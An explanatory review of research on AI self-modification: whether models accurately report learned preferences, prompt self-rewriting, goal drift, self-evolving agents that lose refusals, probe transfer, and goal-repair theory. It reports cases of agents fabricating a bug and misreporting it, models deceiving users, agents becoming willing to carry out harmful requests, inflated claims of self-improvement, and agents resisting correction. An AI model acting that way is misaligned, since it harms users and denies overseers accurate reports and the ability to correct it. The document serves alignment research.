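Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same task to look for an internal difference between models that report their preferences accurately and models that don't. They kept the original weights of the open-weight Qwen3 models fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

In one of their prompts, the model has to choose a hotel for Prometheus. Hotel A is closer to the city centre than hotel B, at 2.8 miles against 4.9. It also has larger rooms, a better rating, less noise and a newer building. Most people would pick A, but Prometheus's preferences are random. The utility of a hotel x to him is:

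U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is his weight on attribute i, and the fraction converts the attribute to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose his weights are the target weights in this invented example:

| Attribute | Target | Behavioural | Accurate report | Conventional report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | 40 | 35 | 50 | −80 |
| Room size | −20 | −30 | −10 | 40 |
| Guest rating | 30 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
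| Noise | 100 | 100 | 90 | −70 |
| Age of building | −60 | −50 | −70 | −30 |

On the 0-to-1 scales, suppose A differs from B by −0.21 in distance, 0.10 in room size, 0.30 in rating, −0.30 in noise and −0.04 in age. A's utility minus B's is then:

40 × (−0.21) − 20 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.30 + 100 × (−0.30) − 60 × (−0.04) = −29

Prometheus prefers B, mainly because it is noisier. The model receives many choices like this one and has to infer his tastes from them.

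The behavioural weights describe what the model learned. To find them, Atkinson and colleagues gave the trained model new pairs of options, recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, and fitted the weights that best reproduced those probabilities. To get the reported weights, they asked the model for five numbers in a conversation that contained none of its earlier choices, and averaged its answers to 24 such requests.

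The correlation between the target and behavioural weights, 0.99 in the example, measures how well the model learned to choose, which Atkinson and colleagues call decision performance. The correlation between the behavioural and reported weights measures the accuracy of the self-report. It is 0.96 for the accurate report and −0.38 for the conventional one, which describes an ordinary guest who wants a quiet, well-rated hotel near the centre. Someone who had never seen the model choose would find the conventional report more believable.

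### Choices change before reports do

Atkinson and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights on 100 characters. All of them reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before this training, every model except the smallest had described its choices better than chance, perhaps because common sense guided both its choices and its descriptions. Training on random preferences disrupted the match between the two, and only the largest model, Qwen3-32B, began to recover it.

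They then adjusted the training settings for Qwen3-32B and compared two copies saved during the same run. At checkpoint 1000, decision performance was 0.82 but self-report accuracy was only 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and self-report accuracy to 0.83, although training had never rewarded the model for describing its preferences.

A self-modifying system that stopped at the earlier checkpoint would already act on its new preferences but describe them badly. Testing its choices would not reveal the problem. If it used those descriptions to choose its next modification, it could protect preferences it no longer had.

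The lag doesn't always occur. In a single run, Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason in writing before it answered, and the early drop in accuracy was much smaller. They don't explain why. The model may have worked through imagined choices and inferred its preferences from those, in which case it would have learned about itself by reading its own text.

They also trained two Gemma-4 models with 15 combinations of settings. Only the larger one, with 31 billion weights, reached both decision performance of at least 0.9 and self-report accuracy of at least 0.8. In those runs the two measures rose together. In the other runs with strong decision performance, self-report accuracy stayed at or below 0.3. Models that choose equally well can therefore differ greatly in self-knowledge, depending on details of the training.

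The Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights had negative scores, which is stranger than a score near zero. Their reports carried some information about their preferences but tended to reverse them. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

### Where the network stores a preference

A network processes each word from its first layer to its last, and a later layer can't pass its results back to an earlier one. Suppose a model puts its preferences into words mostly in its middle layers. A preference stored in a later layer could still change the choice between hotel A and hotel B, but it would come too late to be included in the report.

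Atkinson and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's adapter one layer at a time to see where the model stored its new preferences. They started from the first layer in one series and from the last in another, and each time found the point where half of the effect had disappeared. This point came five or six layers earlier at the accurate checkpoint than at the inaccurate one. An accurate Gemma-4 model also stored its preferences early.

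This shows that early storage and accurate reports occurred together, but later training could have caused both. A better test controls which layers can store the preferences. Qwen3-14B couldn't report its preferences accurately when its adapter covered all 40 layers. When Atkinson and colleagues restricted the adapter to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model's reports became much more accurate, and decision performance still reached at least 0.75.

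To check whether a smaller adapter works better wherever it is, they ran the reverse experiment and trained only the later layers. Accuracy was about zero when they left out the first 20 layers or more, and negative when they left out the first 5, 10 or 15, so the adapter's position mattered. The result for the full adapter also suggests that including the early layers in training isn't enough to put preferences there, since training doesn't reward making them reportable.

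Atkinson and colleagues present early storage as a hypothesis about why reports become accurate. They don't know why the preferences moved earlier in Qwen3-32B.

### Do choice and report use the same parts?

A model could report a preference accurately even if that preference did not cause the report. Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested whether the same parts of the model produce both its choices and its reports.

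One experiment trained two small adapters on the same choices by a new character, one on top of checkpoint 1000 and one on top of checkpoint 3000. It repeated this for other characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but the model built on checkpoint 1000 had a self-report accuracy below 0.3 and the model built on checkpoint 3000 had one above 0.9.

Next they turned each small adapter up from zero to full strength in steps and estimated how much each of its components contributed to the change in the model's predictions. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, which gave two lists of scores. They compared the lists using cosine similarity. If three components scored 3, 4 and 0 for choosing and 6, 8 and 0 for reporting, the similarity would be 1, because the same components matter in the same proportions. If the scores for reporting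 were 0, 0 and 5, the similarity would be 0.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In both groups, the contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 of 64. The contributions to choosing also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate models, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate models seem to have used a preference 11 layers after the point where it could most easily have shaped a report.

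These scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them with an intervention. They ranked the parts of an adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The accurate models needed between an eighth and a twelfth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to restore the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that the accurate models' choices and reports depend on many of the same parts.

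This result is weaker evidence that the sharing makes reports accurate. All the accurate models were built on checkpoint 3000 and all the inaccurate ones on checkpoint 1000, so any other difference between the checkpoints might explain the result. Atkinson and colleagues also looked at checkpoint 1000 alone, which reported some characters' preferences more accurately than others. They found what they call a sign of life, a correlation between similarity and accuracy of only 0.197 across 100 characters, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

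The method also can't reliably classify a single model, because the two groups overlap. Some accurate models had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a mechanism unconnected to its choices.

An advantage of the method is that nobody has to understand the report, which could be in an unknown language or a scrambled format. But this also means that the method can't detect a systematic lie. A model could read its stored preference for noise, reverse the sign and report that it prefers quiet hotels. The report would be false but still grounded, because the model would be using the same parts for both tasks.

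### The proposed requirement

These experiments suggest that, to report a preference, a network must store it early enough for its reporting machinery to use, and the components that store it must drive both the network's choices and its reports. If they do, a modification that changes the choices will tend to change the reports as well.

Omohundro's robot with a stored utility function could meet this requirement easily, because the routine that picks its moves and the routine that describes its goal could read the same file. A trained network has no such file unless training produces something equivalent. Training eventually produced something close to one in Qwen3-32B, but not in the smaller models.

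So far the evidence covers a narrow kind of preference. Each character's utility was a weighted sum of five attributes, whereas a value such as honesty has exceptions and depends on context. Atkinson and colleagues studied adapters rather than fully retrained networks, and did their most detailed work on one family of models. The preferences also belonged to characters, so a model that accurately reports how it would choose a hotel for Prometheus might not be able to report what it would choose for its own successor.

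### Which states a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, starts with the states that a model can talk about and examines what else those states do.

The researchers looked for patterns of activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculated:

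J = average of (change in final-layer activations / small change in this layer's activations)

J is an average over a thousand texts, so that it captures what a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than the pattern's effect in one context. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then applying the step that normally turns the last layer into word probabilities, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

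The J-space is the set of states that can be built from a few of these word patterns. It typically holds about 25 patterns at once and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

To test whether a model's reports depend on the J-space, a small part of its internal representations, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which made up 6% to 7% of the whole, and a part outside it. When they replaced the inside part of "soccer" with that of another sport, the new sport appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger outside part had this effect in 5% of trials, and in none when they also kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

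A model can use information without putting it in the J-space. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, and broke its own lines in about the right place. It had to track the line length to do this, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed this answer to 65, but not where Claude broke its lines.

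A preference could work like the line width. A model might avoid risky options as automatically as it breaks lines, without caution entering the J-space while it chooses. Asking about the preference might bring it into the J-space, as asking about the line width did, but the experiment doesn't show that this would happen with values.

Even information that reaches the J-space may go unreported. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Where it had a clear preference, they asked again and wrote the start of its answer, choosing the option it liked less. The word "BUT" then became prominent in the J-space, so something in the network had registered the conflict. In 88% of cases, however, the model went on to argue for the option it had been given and didn't mention the conflict.

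### Does the workspace need early storage?

This work supports part of the requirement by showing that reports draw on particular states and that information can guide behaviour without being in those states. It also gives some support to the idea that timing matters. In questions like the one about the spider, changing the intermediate concept stopped working about 17% of the network's depth earlier than changing the answer did, presumably because the later step had already used the concept.

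The two studies agree less closely about location. In the Claude models, the J-space carries meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In Qwen3-32B, the peaks at layers 38 and 49 are about 59% and 77% of the way through. If the same boundaries applied to Qwen, the inaccurate models' preferences would lie within the range where a model can put things into words.

The results might be reconciled if a preference also has to be in the right format to be reported. Storing it early would leave more layers to translate it into words, and a preference stored at layer 49 might never be translated. This would also explain how Qwen3-14B could report preferences that its adapter had stored in the first quarter of the network, before the J-space would normally carry much content.

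Researchers could test this by applying the method to both checkpoints of Qwen3-32B. When the model chooses a hotel for Prometheus, words such as "noisy" should appear in the J-space more often at checkpoint 3000 than at checkpoint 1000. The test is practical because Anthropic has released code for the core methods and helped set up a demonstration on open-weight models, according to its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026). However, each pattern corresponds to a single word or part of a word, so the method might find "noise" without showing whether its weight is 90 or −90.

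The workspace study also leaves open whether smaller models have a similar J-space. If they don't, that might help explain why only the largest Qwen model recovered accurate reports.

### Training the report changes the choice

If a model's choices and reports share a cause, training its reports should affect its choices. Anthropic researchers tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the situation. They trained only these reflections, not the model's conduct in the tasks.

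They then gave the model records in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. They asked for a progress summary without asking the model to reflect. On a dishonesty scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more prominent in the J-space before it answered. When the researchers removed 176 patterns for such words, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the original model made no difference.

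The result was less clear on a second test, in which the model had instructions to deceive a user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the relevant patterns raised it only to 0.23. Part of the improvement must have come from something else, possibly including changes the method doesn't detect.

This is the most direct evidence in either study that what a model is ready to say about its principles can affect what it does. It also makes self-description a less neutral check on a self-modifying system, because a system that trained itself to describe its values better could change them in the process. A later report might then be accurate only because the system had come to match its own description.

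## What happens to values over repeated self-modification

A developer can give a language-model agent explicit goals by writing them in its instruction file, which the agent can consult when it considers changing itself. This resembles the arrangement Omohundro predicted, with sentences instead of a utility function. The file preserves a goal only if the text keeps influencing what the agent does and the agent doesn't lose or rewrite it.

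*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tests how written value statements influence a coding agent as it repeatedly improves a program for solving a task. At every iteration, the researchers inserted the same short statement into the agent's instruction file, such as one favouring openness or its opposite, conservation. A separate scorer then ran the saved programs on data held back from the agent. Across a varied set of tasks, the programs' performance depended on which value the file contained. Because the researchers restored the statement each time, the study did not test whether the agent would preserve it.

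### Six models rewrite their own prompts

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let the models write the text. Six models received tools for editing their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt and went through this loop:

1. The model reads its current prompt and a note from the version before it.
2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It holds test conversations with a copy of itself that uses the draft.
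4. It evaluates the results, then adopts the draft or discards it.
5. It starts again from the new prompt, or declares that no further change would help.

In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in others it had to make itself happier, and in the rest it had to make itself better, however it interpreted that. Each model completed three runs of each kind, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. The limit was normally 20 versions, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101. Only the prompt changed, not the weights.

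| Model | Runs it chose to end | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

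The instruction also affected how often models stopped. They ended 15 of 18 runs with no assigned goal, 9 of 18 about happiness, and 7 of 18 about improvement. The two Claude models usually stopped after about three versions, so their values had little time to drift. Most of the evidence about long sequences of changes comes from models that kept going.

The last three columns come from a blind audit of the changes that models had adopted as improvements. Stroganov took questions the models had used in their own tests and generated two new answers to each, one with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, running on the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

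GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons. In one step of its longest run, it had described the new prompt as a "remarkable evolution" after mostly swapping adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". The audit shows that GPT-4o couldn't reliably detect the improvements it had claimed. It doesn't prove that the changes made no difference, because a judge that chooses by position could miss a real difference. GPT-5.1 more often chose the answers from its old prompts, which tended to be shorter and more concrete, even though it had adopted the new prompts.

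The models' 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs contain no mention that a single test conversation might have gone well by chance. A self-modifying system that evaluated its successors without allowing for chance could accept a harmful change after one lucky test.

### What the value words show

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in at least five of each model's nine runs, counting the first and last prompts the model adopted, and were usually present from the first version. GPT-4o kept this vocabulary through 101 versions. No model wrote down a value that favoured deception, manipulation or seeking power.

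The wording was less stable between the first and last versions. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all the words for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. Claude Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This removed the terms for helpfulness and uncertainty, but the model may have stayed helpful, since its training could have made it helpful without any prompt.

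The unchanged weights are also the most likely reason the words lasted. If a model writes about honesty whenever it describes a good assistant, the word will appear in version 100 of its prompt for the same reason as in version 1. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without the rewriting loop, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, so the prompts themselves may not have preserved anything. The study measured the prompts' wording and did not test whether the models became more or less honest.

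### When the changes reach behaviour

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measured drift in a model's output. They ran Qwen3-8B through up to 20 improvement cycles on 189 tasks covering coding, mathematics and factual questions. They used an improvement prompt to produce each new version, so the results apply to revised output, not retrained model weights. Their Goal Drift Index compares the output with the initial model's in meaning, statistical distribution, structure and vocabulary, with weightings of 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. They learned these weightings from human judgements of drift on a small set of tasks.

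Comparing each version with the initial model can catch changes that are too small to notice one at a time. Suppose each version differs from the previous one by 0.05, always in the same direction, and the limit is 0.44, as in the study. Every version would pass a comparison with the one before it, but the ninth change would bring the total difference from the initial model to 0.45, which exceeds the limit.

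The average index was 0.32 for coding, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for factual questions, all below the threshold. Coding scores rose from 0.672 to 0.795, while truthfulness scores rose only from 0.678 to 0.704. The factual tasks produced 170 violations of the study's constraints, 91 of them fabrications.

These figures are weak evidence about goals, because a correct program has to differ from the faulty one it replaces, and a model could change its goal while writing in the same style. The paper also contradicts itself about stability, reporting in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

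In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety changed in agents that modified their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution".

Absolute-Zero is a method in which a model changes its own weights by inventing coding tasks and training itself to solve them. All the models tested became less safe after this training, and measurements every 10 steps over 200 steps showed a gradual decline. Some were base models, which had not been trained to be assistants, so the decline was not always a loss of values that developers had trained in. SEAgent, which trains itself to operate a computer by practising on its recent failures, is a clearer case of such a loss. After this training, it stopped avoiding phishing sites and carried out the kind of harmful instructions it had previously refused.

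An agent's behaviour can change as much without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. They then gave it harmful coding requests. With the strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4%, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter.

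Shao and colleagues found that agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases. This is weaker evidence of value drift, because an agent whose values haven't changed can still write insecure code by mistake.

### Later studies of the same decline

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines agents that save reusable skills to a library. In all 21 combinations of agent and method, the agent wrote unsafe skills. In 19 it later retrieved them, and in 15 it caused harm in a new session. The drop from 21 to 15 shows that an unsafe skill does no harm until the agent retrieves it and acts on it. But the study included malicious tasks, so an agent might have learned the unsafe steps directly from those.

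An agent can become less safe by learning from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored only records of such tasks in memory, from a simulated household and the web. After the early steps, harmful requests succeeded much more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety continued to fall in runs of more than 800 steps.

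*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models under two self-evolution algorithms. Refusal rates started at 96% to 99%, fell 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps, and were around 70% to 75% after 500. In *SEABench* (2026), self-evolving agents failed safety tests in 32% of 3,435 attempts (1,105 failures), compared with 24% for unmodified agents (833 failures). A stress-testing procedure found the sequences of changes used in this comparison, so they may not be typical.

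Together these studies make it likely that self-improvement aimed at performance often weakens refusals, but they don't establish what changed in the agent. It may have stopped caring about harm, become keener to finish its tasks, or become worse at recognising harmful requests. To tell these apart, researchers could ask the modified agent to classify the requests it now accepts. If it labels them harmful, it can still recognise harm, so something else has changed.

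The agents also didn't need to set out to change their values. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) distinguishes how deep a change goes from whether the system represents what it is changing. A change can affect a single rule, the rule that controls other rules, or the criterion the system uses to evaluate results, and the system need not represent even that criterion explicitly. A coding agent that saves a tip about working faster may therefore change how it weighs speed against caution without considering that trade-off.

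### Why some changes are hard to undo

Restoring an earlier version works well for an agent's instruction file but less well for its memory or weights. Harmful memories may be hard to find among entries that look harmless, and restoring saved weights also discards everything useful the system has learned since.

Tallam puts these differences into a score for how hard a layer of an agent is to govern:

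load = rate of change × effect on other layers × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

All the inputs are illustrative values from 0 to 1. The written self-description scores 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.02. Memory scores 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.61, and self-modified weights score 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 / 0.20, or 0.90. The self-description changes most often but scores lowest because people can easily read and restore it.

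Monitoring only the readable layer can therefore be misleading. When Tallam restored the original self-description in the memory experiment, the match between the agent's answers and its self-description fell from 7.0 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Tallam recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes, and comparing its behaviour over time with a baseline instead of approving each edit separately.

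### Goals that grow back

If restoring the text doesn't always restore a value, deleting the text may not always remove one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, a post from July 2026, builds an account of values on this possibility. He distinguishes three ways for a system to have a goal:

- The goal is stored if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system.
- It is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself are constrained not to drift away from it.
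- It is possessed if the system's ordinary processes rebuild it after someone deletes the statement, and the rebuilt goal controls behaviour again.

Suppose someone deletes the line "deliver parcels intact" from a delivery robot's goals. A robot that only stored the goal may start driving over potholes, while one that possessed it could recover the line from its memories of broken cups and upset customers, and then go back to slowing down.

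Goertzel thinks that most current AI systems store their goals without possessing them, because if someone replaced a prompt with its opposite, the system would pursue that instead. Stroganov's prompt-rewriting runs complicate this slightly, because the models started with an empty prompt and wrote honesty and curiosity into it themselves. But possession also requires the goal to regain control of behaviour, which Stroganov did not measure. The weights may have controlled behaviour throughout, in which case starting with an empty prompt did not remove any goals.

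To describe drift, Goertzel imagines a dial that shows how far a system is from holding a goal securely. Deliberate changes and accidental damage turn the dial up, and repair turns it down. The drift stays below a fixed ceiling if, in every cycle:

repair > disruption from deliberate changes + damage

The post describes this condition without figures, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose the delivery robot's dial runs from 0 to 100, and at 100 the goal has no control left. The robot modifies itself once a day, which adds 5 points, and forgetting adds another 3. If repair can remove 10 points a day, the dial rises to 8 and returns to 0 each day, no matter how many days this continues.

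If repair can remove only 6 points a day, 2 are left over each day. The dial stands at 20 after ten days and reaches 100 on the 47th, although no single day added more than 8. Inspecting each modification separately would not reveal the problem. The robot could avoid it by modifying itself only every second day. Over two days, one modification and two days of forgetting would add 11 points, and repair could remove 12. Goertzel similarly concludes that a system can tolerate larger changes if it allows more time for repair between them.

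He also explains why a system needs both repair and a check on its deliberate changes. Without repair, forgetting and corruption slowly wear the goal away, even if the check is perfect. A system with good repair but no check could still make one very large modification that destroys both the goal and the memories from which it might have been rebuilt.

A technical paper with the same main title contains the theorems, proofs and a guide to building the mechanism in Hyperon, an AI architecture Goertzel helped design. Researchers could test the theory by copying an agent, deleting a goal's statement, the memories that support the goal or the goal's links to action, and timing the recovery. They could then use the results to predict how the agent would recover from other kinds of damage. Goertzel wrote that the mathematics was finished and the experiments would come soon, so the condition was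 still untested when he published the post.

A restored goal may still be the wrong one. A reader of the post commented that the dial registers any movement away from the present goal, whether damage or justified correction. If engineers corrected a mistaken goal, the repair process could restore the mistake. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent resists correction for a similar reason. Tallam's experiment may be a small example of an unwanted disposition outlasting its text, because the decisive style persisted after the instruction to be decisive was gone.

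Memories may also support more than one goal. The delivery robot's record of 100 motorway trips fits both "value speed" and "value intact parcels", so if the robot lost one of these goals, it might rebuild the other instead. Goertzel suggests checking whether every possible order of repairs rebuilds the same goal. He argues that if two orders lead to different goals, the system never had a single definite value.

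### Whether probes and reports survive new weights

In Hyperon, the dial could count missing or disconnected items in the part of a knowledge graph that holds a value. A neural network has no such graph, so a researcher would need something like a probe, and the probe would have to keep working after the weights changed.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes for harmful requests. He trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on text written by its R1 model. He measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

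The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. On the successors, the scores changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of requests. Yet training had rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests by 17 to 35 degrees. If only the rotation mattered, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups after a rotation of θ, or about 82% at 35 degrees. On the DeepSeek models it kept 88% to 98%, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

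The probes' cut-off points were less reliable than their rankings. At the default cut-off, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek models. A similar shift in a probe for caution could make a successor look bolder or more cautious when only the scale had changed.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that a tool made to turn one network's intermediate activations into word predictions also worked well on a fine-tuned version of that network. But a probe's design affects how well it transfers. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a model will do on tasks. One type kept an AUC of about 0.75 from an early stage of training to the last, while the AUC of another fell from 0.67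 to 0.56.

None of these studies probed values, which are harder to probe because the correct labels change if fine-tuning changes the model's preferences. Tsatsos could use the same labels before and after training, since a request for help with a murder is harmful whatever the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen to be sadistic, and their preference probes barely transferred to it. This is only one model, but it suggests that a probe could fail just when someone needs it to detect a changed value. Using a probe to select modifications also favours changes that the probe misreads.

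A model's self-reports can become outdated, as Qwen3-32B's did partway through its training, so reports that were accurate before a modification need checking afterwards.

Researchers can check both a probe and a self-report against the modified system's choices in a new set of comparisons, including choices about further modifications. This can take a lot of work. Autenrieth's study of teaching scenarios needed 102,960 answers from one model, and a system that retrained itself daily would need a new set each time.
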